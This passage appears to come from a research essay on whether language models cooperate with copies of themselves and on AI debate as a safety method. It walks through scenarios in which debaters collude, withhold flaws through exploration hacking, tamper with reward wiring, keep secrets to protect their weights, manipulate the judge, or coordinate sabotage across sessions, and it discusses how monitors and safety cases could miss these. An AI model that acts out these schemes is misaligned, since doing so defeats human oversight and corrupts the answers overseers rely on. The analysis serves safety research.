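The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, a larger relative of the model in SPIRAL. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to put collective welfare first, told it to put its own points first, or gave it no priority. In the first study, the models wrote out their reasoning and were reminded of the rules and their opponent's identity every round. In the second, the researchers removed the written reasoning and the reminders, and reworded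 the instructions. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it thought it was playing itself, for pairs with matching instructions. Each figure comes from 100 games per condition.

| Model | Study 1, collective | Study 1, neutral | Study 1, selfish | Study 2, collective | Study 2, neutral | Study 2, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
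| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | 0.1 | 2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models with selfish instructions gave 2 to 3 points more to a supposed copy, and models with collective instructions gave less. (One sentence in the paper says the selfish pairs also gave less, but its table and summary show them giving more.) A constant preference for copies would have raised contributions under both instructions. One possible explanation is that the models predicted a copy would reason as they did, which would lead a selfish player to expect more cooperation. That doesn't easily explain why a public-spirited player would give less. Most of the effect vanished in the second study, so it depended heavily on the reminders, the wording or the written reasoning.

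Only the third study used real copies. Four instances of one model played together with the same instructions, for 50 games per condition. With collective instructions, Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points more when it was told that the others were copies, the reverse of its result in the first study. With selfish instructions, being told this made no significant difference to Sonnet 4, made Qwen3 more generous, and made Llama 4 give less as the game went on. It made no significant difference to GPT-4o under any instructions. The three studies show that telling a model it is playing itself can change how it plays, but the sign of λ is not consistent across them.

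Copies of a model don't always cooperate, either. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested groups of four models in a similar game, mixing GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Groups with more o1 players cooperated less and earned less, so the most cooperative groups were four instances of GPT-4o and the least cooperative were four instances of o1.

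### Cooperating because the other will

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why a model might cooperate with something like itself. Their main game was a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. An agent that treats the other's move as fixed and gives the other's payoff a weight of λ should therefore cooperate only if 2λ − 1 is positive, which means λ is above 0.5.

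The prompt asked nine models to maximise their own points and gave a percentage for how similarly the other player reasoned. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and never cooperated above that level. Each setting had only ten answers, so the individual cooperation rates are rough.

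A model with no concern for the other player can arrive at cooperation as follows. Suppose it expects that if it switches from defecting to cooperating, a player who reasons the same way will switch too, with probability b. Cooperating then earns it 2b on average, while staying with defection earns 1. It gains by switching if

2b − 1 > 0.

This is the condition for a caring player with b in place of λ, so the two motives lead to cooperation at the same point. The written reasoning suggests which one was at work. Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the reasons given, and it found concern for the player's own points throughout but rarely concern for everyone's total. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the similarity score rose.

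Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. Evidential decision theory accepts it and causal decision theory rejects it. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to the evidential view, so such reasoning may become more common as models improve. They also cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation varied with whether models expected the other player to reason as they did, not with whether the players were the same model.

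Constant-sum games discourage this reasoning no more than they discourage a moderate λ. Suppose two copies play a symmetric zero-sum game, and one finds a strategy that would gain it g points if the other did not change. With probability b, the other adopts the same strategy and each averages 0. The expected gain is (1 − b)·g, which is positive for every b below 1. A player that believes its copy will probably mirror it still prefers the better strategy, so the reward gives it no reason to drop the belief.

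Some of the models cooperated on very little evidence of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores described as coming from comparisons of coin tosses or die rolls. Models also rated one another as very similar after reading each other's explanations, even on hard exam questions where their answers often differed. If a model will cooperate with anything labelled "similar to you", being told that it faces a copy may affect its behavior more than actually facing one.

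### Opposed debaters that drift into agreement

Copies assigned opposite sides of an argument might also stop opposing each other and come to agree. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of instances of the same model take the roles of supporter and opposer on 20 controversial topics and argue for 20 turns. Another model scored the transcripts for agreement from 0 to 1. Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12 and rebutted its copy more than any other model did. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano averaged 0.84 and hardly ever rebutted its copy, although it used the most forceful language.

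None of these debaters received a reward for winning, so their drift is how models behave before any competitive training. The amount of drift also varies too much between models to be explained by their being copies alone. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models still tended to move towards a neutral position, whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it. Grok kept to its assigned side.

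Something similar happens between models with partly opposed interests. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), one agent bought a hotel room, a car or supplies from another, which usually ran on a different model. Depending on the buyer's model, between 5% and 70% of conversations contained a lapse in which an agent adopted its partner's role, such as a hotel guest that began to propose packages as if it worked for the hotel. The lapses usually came after seven or more turns, and reasoning models were only slightly less prone to them. Requiring agents to fill in fixed fields cut the rate to 9%. An agent that adopts its partner's role can appear generous toward the partner without giving the partner's interests any weight.

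Models also concede when arguing with people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had models defend an assigned position to human participants. The models conceded in 0.8% of conversations on a participant's first trial and in 9.0% on the fifth. Nearly half of all concessions came from one question, where the model had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5. The correct answer is day 9, and the models conceded 54% of the time, partly because the position they were defending was false.

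Researchers often attribute this kind of yielding to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree too readily that probably comes from training on human approval. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using debates where each model began with its own answer to a question instead of an assigned side. They counted the cases in which one of two debaters started out right but the pair failed to agree on the right answer.

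| Pair | Hard exam questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 62.7% | 81.7% |
| Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 62.1% | 86.4% |
| One of each | 55.3% | 80.4% |

The mixed pair did one to seven points better, so having different weights had a small effect. The counts also include pairs that still disagreed at the end, so they overstate how often a debater abandoned a correct answer to reach agreement.

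More recent models seem steadier. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) ran 200 debates among copies of GPT-5.4 mini, and the majority went from right to wrong once and from wrong to right ten times. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models debated 50 questions of opinion and ended with the option they started with in more than 92% of cases, whatever the mix of models. Instructions to be friendly or hostile changed how much agreement the models expressed far more than they changed the models' positions. Even under hostile instructions, copies leaned towards disagreement in only 12.0% of replies, compared with 43.7% for models from different developers. Copies may have disagreed less because they held the same opinion from the start.

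A debater may also change its answer without any influence from the other side. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates such changes from those caused by influence, and reports that GPT-4o changed its answers on reflection alone at rates of 24% to 47%, depending on the subject. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), populations of agents running on one model started out polarised over a statement and ended up agreeing with it, whether the statement was that a boat was the same boat or a different one. This looks more like a bias towards agreeing with the statement than deference to one another.

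If drifting into agreement lowered a debater's reward, competitive training would probably reduce the drift, because a debater that concedes usually loses. A weight λ on the copy's payoff, however, does not lower the debater's reward in a constant-sum game. Drift into agreement is therefore poor evidence about λ, and if it disappeared after training, that would not show that λ had fallen to zero. Researchers have also reported language models acting to protect other models, which could come from a positive weight on others' payoffs or from a general reluctance to do harm.

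### Two choices that separate care, indifference and spite

Two choices are enough to measure λ roughly, if the total payoff depends on which option the model picks. In each choice, the model decides how many points it and its copy receive, and the copy does nothing.

- Choice one is between 1 for itself and 0 for the copy, and 0.8 for itself and 1 for the copy.
- Choice two is between 1 for each, and 0.9 for itself and 0 for the copy.

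With U = own points + λ × the copy's points, the options have these values:

| λ | Choice one, first option | Choice one, second option | Choice two, first option | Choice two, second option | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | first, first |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | second, first |
| −1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | first, second |

In choice one, the model can give up 0.2 so that its copy gains 1, and it will if λ is above 0.2. In choice two, it can give up 0.1 so that its copy loses 1, and it will if λ is below −0.1. A model that declines both has a λ between −0.1 and 0.2, which is close to indifference but doesn't prove it. No value of λ would lead a model to accept both, so that pattern would suggest random answers or a different kind of goal.

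More choices narrow the range of possible values for λ. If the second option in choice one were 1 − p for the model and 1 for the copy, the model would take it whenever λ is above p, so the experimenter could estimate λ by varying p until the model switches. A model that dislikes unequal outcomes would make the same picks as a caring model, the second option in choice one and the first in choice two. To tell them apart, the experimenter could offer 1 each, or 0.9 for the model and 2 for the copy. The model that dislikes unequal outcomes would choose the equal split, while a model with λ = 0.5 would choose the second option.

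Psychologists measure the same quantity in people as *social value orientation*. In the usual version, which *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes, a person makes six choices, each among nine ways of dividing points with someone else. The score is an angle computed from the average amounts the person keeps and gives:

angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)).

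*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) represents a player's orientation as a point on a circle, with the player's own payoff on the horizontal axis and other people's on the vertical. The angle is measured from a centre at (50, 50), so someone who keeps 90 on average and gives 60 scores arctan(10/40), or about 14 degrees. A player who could choose any point on the circle and wanted to maximise U would go in the direction (1, λ), so λ is the tangent of the angle. This is only approximate when players make six choices with nine options each, but it lets us translate the usual categories into values of λ.

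| Category | Angle | Approximate λ |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | above 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 22.45° to 57.15° | 0.41 to 1.55 |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | below −0.21 |

The three attitudes in the two-choice test correspond to angles of 0, about 27 and −45 degrees, which fall in the individualistic, cooperative and competitive categories respectively. A weight of 1 corresponds to 45 degrees, so constant-sum reward puts no direct pressure on competitive or individualistic players, or on cooperative players at angles up to 45 degrees, which cover roughly two-thirds of the cooperative range. If language models' prosocial scores reflect a real weight on others, many models could go through self-play with that weight unchanged.

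An experimenter could give a model these choices before and after zero-sum self-play. Training a second copy of the starting model on single-player puzzles for the same length of time would show how much of any change came from extra training in general. The recipient should sometimes be a copy, sometimes a different model and sometimes a person, because only a difference between recipients shows regard for the copy as such. Each condition needs several training runs, because a single run can give an odd result, as may have happened with MARSHAL's model trained on two competitive games.

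### What would spoil the test

A model might recognise the choices as a test and give the answers it expects its developers want. Long and Teplica saw signs of suspicion in their first study, where Sonnet 4 remarked on the repeated reminders in 41 rounds. At one point it counted the seventh reminder and noted the "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". These rounds were a tiny share of the total, but a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

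A model's choice can also depend on whether it recognises the game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) had copies play the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% whatever the payoffs when the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but mixed their choices erratically when the labels were "Circle" and "Square". A small model usually defected, but because it recognised the named game rather than because it had worked out the payoffs. A test should therefore give the two choices neutral labels and use many different payoffs. Only a model that weighs payoffs, rather than reacting to words, should change its answer when the price p crosses its λ.

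The instructions can also determine the result. A model told to maximise its own points, as in the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, has in effect been told to act as if λ were 0. If it has no instructions, it is unclear whether points matter to it, and if they don't, its choices may only reflect politeness. It would help to tie points to something the model needs for a task, such as the number of attempts it may make, but the model could still treat the task as what matters and the copy as a distraction.

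A model's questionnaire answers may also be imitation. Tests of social value orientation appear in many published papers, and a model may reproduce the answers people usually give, which tend to be generous. Models can also act out an orientation on request. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, players assigned a selfish orientation asked for more resources than they offered far more often than players assigned a generous one. If the model is playing a character that self-play leaves unchanged, its answers would stay the same even if it had come to treat its copy differently in real work. Choices within a longer task that isn't described as a matter of sharing would be less likely to prompt the familiar answers.

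Correlated choice is the hardest problem to remove. Suppose both copies face choice one, each deciding for the pair, and their points add up. If both take the first option, each ends with 1, but if both take the second, each gets 0.8 from its own decision and 1 from the other's, for a total of 1.8. A purely selfish model that expects its copy to choose as it does will therefore take the second option, and it will also take the first option in choice two. Its answers match those of a model that cares about its copy with λ = 0.5, because both give up 0.2 whenever b is above 0.2.

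Letting only one copy choose, and telling the model so, removes most of this motive. The experimenter can also run a version in which both copies choose. If the model is generous only in that version, the generosity probably came from the expected correlation. But if the model knows that a coin toss decided which copy got to choose, it might still reason that it does best, on average over both results of the toss, if whichever copy chooses is generous. To avoid this, the experimenter could fix the roles so that the recipient is a copy that never chooses for anyone.

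The spiteful pattern is easier to interpret in one respect, because a selfish model that expects its copy to choose as it does has no reason to give up 0.1 points to deprive the copy of a point. Competitive training could still produce the pattern by making the model treat any two scores as a contest, in which 0.9 against 0 is a win and 1 against 1 is only a draw. The behavior would count as spite if it continued after the experimenter explained that the scores were not being compared, and as a misreading of the rules if it stopped.

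## AI debate: a safety proposal that relies on opposed rewards

AI debate depends more directly than most safety proposals on copies opposing each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A person often can't tell whether an expert's answer is right, but may be able to tell once another expert points out a mistake in it. In a debate, two copies of one system argue in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each copy should have an incentive to expose the other's errors.

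### How a debate works

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and chooses the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a person deciding where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. It follows one line of argument and leaves out everything else, such as Bali's beaches, so a short exchange can settle a question with many considerations. This works only if a debater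 that has a good objection raises it.

The mathematics shows where the opposition enters. Let H be the judge, treated as a fixed procedure that returns 1 if it accepts the first debater's case. A debate with one statement x and one reply y settles the question q according to whether

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1.

The first debater wins if it can make a statement that the judge accepts no matter how the other debater replies. Longer debates repeat this pattern of statement and reply. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

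One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers up to some very large number. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong, and the opponent points out which. They repeat this with the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For numbers up to a trillion, this takes about 40 steps.

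The phrase "whatever the other debater replies" assumes an opponent that looks for the most damaging reply and uses it. If the opponent holds back, the formula reduces to ∃x: H(q, x) = 1, which means only that the first debater can find something the judge will accept, even if it is a persuasive lie.

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they say experiments must test. They want the debaters to be evenly matched, which self-play with shared weights achieves, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one couldn't refute. They also point out that a trained system can answer questions without a debate. No opponent then checks its answers, and their honesty depends on what the system learned to pursue.

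The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar could change its digit during the game, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

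This result shows that opposed players can inform a judge who sees very little. It does not show that training produces opposed players, because Irving and colleagues did not train the players. They used a search program written to choose pixels that would win the debate.

### Why the rewards have to cancel

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea. The judge cannot measure honesty directly, so the debaters could collude by making statements that sound consistent but are both false.

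Other safety researchers have argued that many well-meant changes to the reward would break debate in the same way. In one example, a debater notices a serious but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, with a 10% risk of confusing the judge. To maximise its reward, the debater should point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but keep quiet if the trainers penalise both debaters for an inconclusive debate.

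The numbers work if the 5 points apply only to debates in which the judge is not confused. Suppose the debaters are evenly matched, and a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the debater points out the flaw, the judge can follow the argument 90% of the time, and the debater wins 55% of those debates. It therefore wins 49.5% of all debates and loses 40.5%, and the judge is confused in the other 10%.

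| | Flaw stays hidden | Flaw raised, confusion is a draw | Flaw raised, confusion is a loss for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater that noticed the flaw | 0 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Its opponent | 0 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

If an inconclusive debate counts as a draw, the rewards sum to zero, and staying silent about a flaw would help only the opponent. If it counts as a loss for both, both debaters are better off when the flaw stays hidden, even though neither cares about the other. The example is close, since the debater would point out the flaw if its chance of winning a clear debate were 56% instead of 55%. A harsher penalty would lead debaters to hide more flaws. At −2 for an inconclusive debate, pointing out this flaw would lower the debater's expected reward by 0.11.

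Bonuses for short replies, like those in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with tic-tac-toe and Hanabi, could also discourage objections, because explaining a subtle flaw takes words. Trainers can still refine the scoring as long as the two rewards sum to zero. Irving and colleagues worry that a losing debater might try something misleading because it has little to lose. They suggest letting the judge give one debater any score between −1 and 1 and the other its negative. A debater would then get less reward for a risky lie that lowers its average score.

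### Goals that both debaters can satisfy

Opposed rewards give debaters that want to win no reason to collude. But a network may instead learn to want something that went along with winning in training. In one objection to debate, the judge announces the result with a switch that sends a one-volt pulse down a wire in the winner's hardware. A debater that had learned to want a high voltage on its own wire would have earned the same reward as one that wanted to win. Two such debaters could then collude to persuade the judge to connect both wires to a power supply.

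The table shows the voltages, assuming a supply of 10 volts.

| Event | Debater 1's wire | Debater 2's wire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge picks debater 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The judge picks debater 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The judge connects both wires to the supply | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Training includes only the events in the first two rows, where the total is constant and the two goals look strictly opposed. The third event satisfies both debaters' goals far better than any debate could.

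Neither debater needs to care about the other for this to happen. Suppose each values its own voltage plus λ times its copy's. An even debate is then worth 0.5 + 0.5λ on average and the power supply is worth 10 + 10λ, so a debater prefers the supply whenever λ is above −1. At exactly −1, it wants only a higher voltage than its copy and gains nothing from the supply. But constant-sum reward doesn't directly push λ that low. Even if self-play made copies completely indifferent to each other (λ = 0), as designers hope, these two would still cooperate.

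In another version of the objection, the debaters learn different proxies. Suppose the judge presses a button if the first debater wins and leaves it alone if the second wins. The first debater might learn to want a finger on the button, and the second might learn to want no current in the button's circuit. Both would be satisfied if someone unplugged the button and then pressed it.

Defenders of debate reply that copies would learn the same proxy. If both care about whether the finger is on the button, the first wants it on and the second wants it off, so rewiring cannot satisfy both. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because one network could learn different proxies for different sides of the debate.

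The reply fails for goals that refer to the debater itself. Both copies may want "a high voltage on my wire", but "my wire" is a different wire for each of them, and only the judge's switch kept both wires from being high at once. "I keep running" and "the judge believes me" are goals of the same kind. A network that has practised persuading judges seems likely to adopt the second as a proxy, and two debaters could both satisfy it without touching any hardware, by agreeing on a false answer that the judge finds plausible. Language models that drift into agreement in unrewarded debates may do something similar out of habit, without having such a goal.

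Defenders also reply that the problem is not specific to debate. A single system rewarded through the same switch would also want its wire connected to the supply, so designers have to prevent tampering in any case. They could do this by confining the system, by making sure it doesn't want to tamper, or by using one too weak to succeed. Debate would then address the narrower problem of getting honest answers from a system that can win only by argument.

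This reply seems right, but it removes a benefit some people hoped debate would have, which was that each debater would stop the other from cheating. If one used radio signals to press the button, for example, the other would jam them. A debater has a motive to do this when the cheating would let only its opponent win, but not when it would benefit both. Designers should therefore use protections that would be adequate for a single system and not count the second debater as a guard. Defenders who give this reply accept that conclusion for equipment tampering, and would rely on the opponent only to counter manipulative arguments.

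*The “AI Debate” Debate* describes one such protection, which is to put the human moderator in a sealed box and end the debate when the moderator leaves. A debater would then gain nothing by tricking the moderator into running a harmful program outside, because the debate would be over before the program ran. If the box had no power supply, the scheme with the wires would fail too. The argument assumes the debaters care only about the debate in progress.

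### Repeated debates

Some safety researchers have suggested that a series of debates resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which debaters that care about later debates could cooperate. Two players who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma earn more between them than two who defect, but debate offers no such surplus. Let c be the total reward in each debate, and suppose both copies count a reward one debate later at a fraction δ of its value. Over T debates, their total rewards R₁ and R₂ satisfy

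R₁ + R₂ = c · (1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹).

The right-hand side depends on the number of debates and on δ, but not on what the debaters do, so a repeated constant-sum game is still constant-sum. If one copy does better over the whole series, the other does worse by the same amount.

Suppose the copies agreed to take turns losing. Over 100 debates each would win 50, which is what evenly matched debaters expect. If the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the series is long, the copy that wins first gets 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, and the other gets −0.53. The second copy would do better to refuse. Irving and colleagues likewise conclude that remembering past debates doesn't change optimal play, because a debater can do as well by treating each debate separately.

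There are exceptions when the copies value the same rewards differently. An impatient copy could win now and let a patient one win later, but copies with the same weights are probably equally patient. Copies that dislike risk might both prefer a certain 50 wins in 100 debates to an even contest, in which each would usually win between 40 and 60. In a series of known length, this agreement tends to break down because the copy due to lose the last debate gains nothing by losing it. Neither copy then has a reason to keep the agreement in the debate before, and so on back to the start.

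Otherwise, the copies can both gain only in something other than reward. Suppose each copy knows a secret that would win it the debate but would also lead the developers to change the copies' shared weights. If both keep the secret, neither gains an advantage, and each gets a benefit G from keeping its weights. If only one reveals it, that copy wins. If both do, the debate is even. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

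| | The other keeps the secret | The other reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the secret | G, G | −1, 1 |
| Reveals it | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If G is between 0 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy does better by revealing the secret whatever the other does, but both do better if neither reveals it than if both do. If G is above 1, it is a Stag Hunt, and each copy should keep the secret if it expects the other to. The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the debaters sharing an interest outside the game, and does not hold for their rewards alone.

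Patience matters in the repeated version. A copy that reveals the secret gains 1 immediately and loses G in every debate afterwards, so it does better to keep the secret if

G / (1 − δ) > 1, that is, if δ > 1 − G.

If G is 0.1, δ has to be above 0.9. Copies that care only about the current debate would reveal the secret, so episodic myopia, not the constant sum, would protect the judge.

Copies that expect to make the same choice don't need patience to keep a secret. If each expects the other to match its choice with probability b, keeping the secret is better when b is above 2/(2 + G), or about 95% when G is 0.1. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies easy for an opponent to spot. It would also give two copies with a secret a channel that the judge could not read.

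Irving and colleagues also describe a case where a longer horizon changes a debater's choice. One debater tries to hack the debate software so that both sides win every later debate. Its opponent could win the current debate, worth 1, by reporting the attempt. If the hack has a 1% chance of success, letting it go ahead is worth about 0.01 to a debater that counts only one debate, but 10 to one that counts the next thousand. The hack replaces the constant-sum reward with another, so it doesn't contradict the formula above.

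A zero-sum reward does not shorten a debater's time horizon, and some uses of debate might lengthen it. If the judge has to choose the better of two business plans, a debater wins by forecasting their effects years ahead, and it might learn to aim for those effects as well as predict them. A developer who compares many versions of a debater over thousands of debates and keeps the most successful would favour whatever helps in the long run. However, ordinary training discourages any bargain that lowers a debater's reward in the current debate, as long as the debater sometimes tries departing from it.

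### Withheld flaws and lost reward

Buhl and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, argue for debate on the grounds that a debater who colludes gives up reward. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in their case is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection.

The safety case needs four claims. The agent must have learned to play the debate game nearly optimally, and nearly optimal play must mean that its answers are mostly correct. Its error rate must stay low while the company uses it, and the few errors it makes must not be able to cause serious harm.

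Collusion threatens the claim about optimal play, because a training algorithm reinforces only behaviour that a model tries. Suppose a debater points out a certain kind of flaw with probability p, and doing so earns Δ more reward than keeping quiet. In the simplest model, with one adjustable number for this choice, the average push toward pointing out the flaw is

p(1 − p) · Δ.

If Δ is 0.1 and p is one half, the push is 0.025. With the same Δ and a p of one in 10,000, it is about 0.00001. If p is one in a billion, a million debates will almost certainly include no example to reinforce. A debater that was exploration hacking would keep p near zero, so training would never change its habit of staying silent.

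Buhl and colleagues require an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't missing out on much higher reward from strategies it hasn't tried. A debater that deliberately withholds a flaw could have earned more by mentioning it, so the guarantee would rule out this behavior whatever the motive. Researchers then need to establish only whether the model could have scored higher, not whether it is scheming, which is hard to define.

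They suggest several ways to obtain the evidence. A trusted model could write many candidate arguments for each debate. If the best of these regularly beat the debater's own, the debater is probably earning less reward than it could. Researchers could also freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater then did much worse, its earlier results had depended on an opponent that was not playing its best.

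Wang and colleagues found KataGo's blind spot by training an opponent against a frozen version of the program, but that opponent began as a random network. A debater's opponent would probably start as a copy of the debater, and a copy that tended to avoid some objection might keep avoiding it during the extra training. Starting from a separately trained model would make the test stronger.

Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust exploration guarantees. They call this a major gap and expect a solution to need new methods for examining a model's internal workings. They do not think current techniques can support a strong case of this kind.

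Models may stop playing their best once conditions change, so the company would keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions after training and regularly retrain it with the same reward. A debater that stopped reporting flaws once deployed would again lose reward.

As a further check on research papers that leave the data centre, a version of the model trained as a checker would debate each one several times. The company would use a paper only if it passed every debate. The extra debates would add nothing if every copy withheld or overlooked the same objection, just as a second checker would add nothing if it shared KataGo's blind spot.

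### What the safety case leaves out

An exploration guarantee detects only behaviour that lowers reward. The debaters that want a high voltage on their own wires would pass the test because they play perfectly in training, where winning is the only way to get that voltage. A debater with a λ of 0.5 would also pass, as long as the rewards cancelled. Continued training might not correct the wire scheme either, because it would reinforce the tampering if the power supply also raised the recorded reward.

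Debate can also fail without either debater having a motive to make it fail. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation, even if both know that a flaw exists. In ordinary debate, a dishonest debater could use such arguments to avoid losing. Buhl and colleagues hope to prevent this with a format in which one debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each. This format would not help if both copies were hiding a flaw.

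The judge is another weak point. People are too slow to judge every debate, so the company would train a model to predict their verdicts. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Zero-sum reward sets the debaters against each other but not against the judge. Defenders answer that the judge could be a much weaker model, which might be incapable of such a scheme.

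Critics also worry that two superhuman debaters might compete to manipulate the judge instead of explaining subtle truths. Zero-sum rewards don't prevent this, because a debater who wins by manipulation still gains exactly what its opponent loses. Defenders hope honesty will have an advantage when debaters examine one small claim at a time, because a debater could then lose over a single misleading step instead of burying it among many others.

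Finally, the argument covers only *low-stakes* uses, in which a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, and sabotaging a research project would take ten bad ones. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million with an error rate of 0.1%, and about 54% with an error rate of 1%.

Errors that a model chose to make would not be independent. A system that made no errors in 99 sessions and 100 in the next would also have an average error rate of 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues would reset the data centre between sessions to keep the agent from coordinating across them. But they note that sessions might still coordinate without communicating, because the same system runs in all of them. The same reasoning led some models to cooperate with players described as similar to themselves.

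Retraining after a mistake would come too late in uses where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to extend the case to such uses, for example by running debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they are far from confident that these would work.

### Debaters trained by self-play

The digit experiment used a search program, so it could not show how trained debaters behave. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to debate as the original proposal described. The debaters argued over questions about a short story that they could read and the judge could not. Training them to win made the judge more accurate.

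If self-play had taught the copies to stop criticising each other, the judge would probably have learned less from the debates as training went on, so the result is evidence that the trained copies opposed each other. But it can't show whether they were indifferent to each other, for the same reason as in matching pennies. Training also gave them nothing to gain by colluding, so it didn't test whether they would collude if they could gain from it.

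Experiments with other debaters have had mixed results. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two rounds did not help judges who had limited time to look at the story under debate. A study published in 2023 found that debate did help on the same questions. Its researchers attributed the different result to three changes. The debates were longer and ended only when the judge chose, the judges could not read the story at all, and they could ask questions. A 2024 study found that human and AI judges both became more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

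Buhl and colleagues conclude from this research that debate has helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but has not so far helped when the judge had nearly as much information. This is a serious limitation, because the proposal is also meant for systems that reason better than their judges, not only for those that have more information.

Researchers could use the penalty for inconclusive debates to test whether copies care about each other's reward. Suppose again that raising a flaw has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, in which case both debaters lose. The experimenter plants flaws that vary in how much they help the debater that points them out. A debater that puts weight λ on its copy's reward gains by raising a flaw only if λ is below the value in the last column.

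| Chance of winning if the judge follows the argument | Own reward for raising the flaw | Copy's reward | Raises the flaw if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| 60% | 0.08 | −0.28 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.57 |

An indifferent debater would raise the 60% flaw, while one with a λ of 0.5 would leave it out and raise only the 70% flaw. If the trainers scored confusion as a draw, both kinds of debater would raise all three flaws. A debater might also hold back because it expected its copy to do the same in return. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to plant a flaw in only one side's answers and use a single debate.
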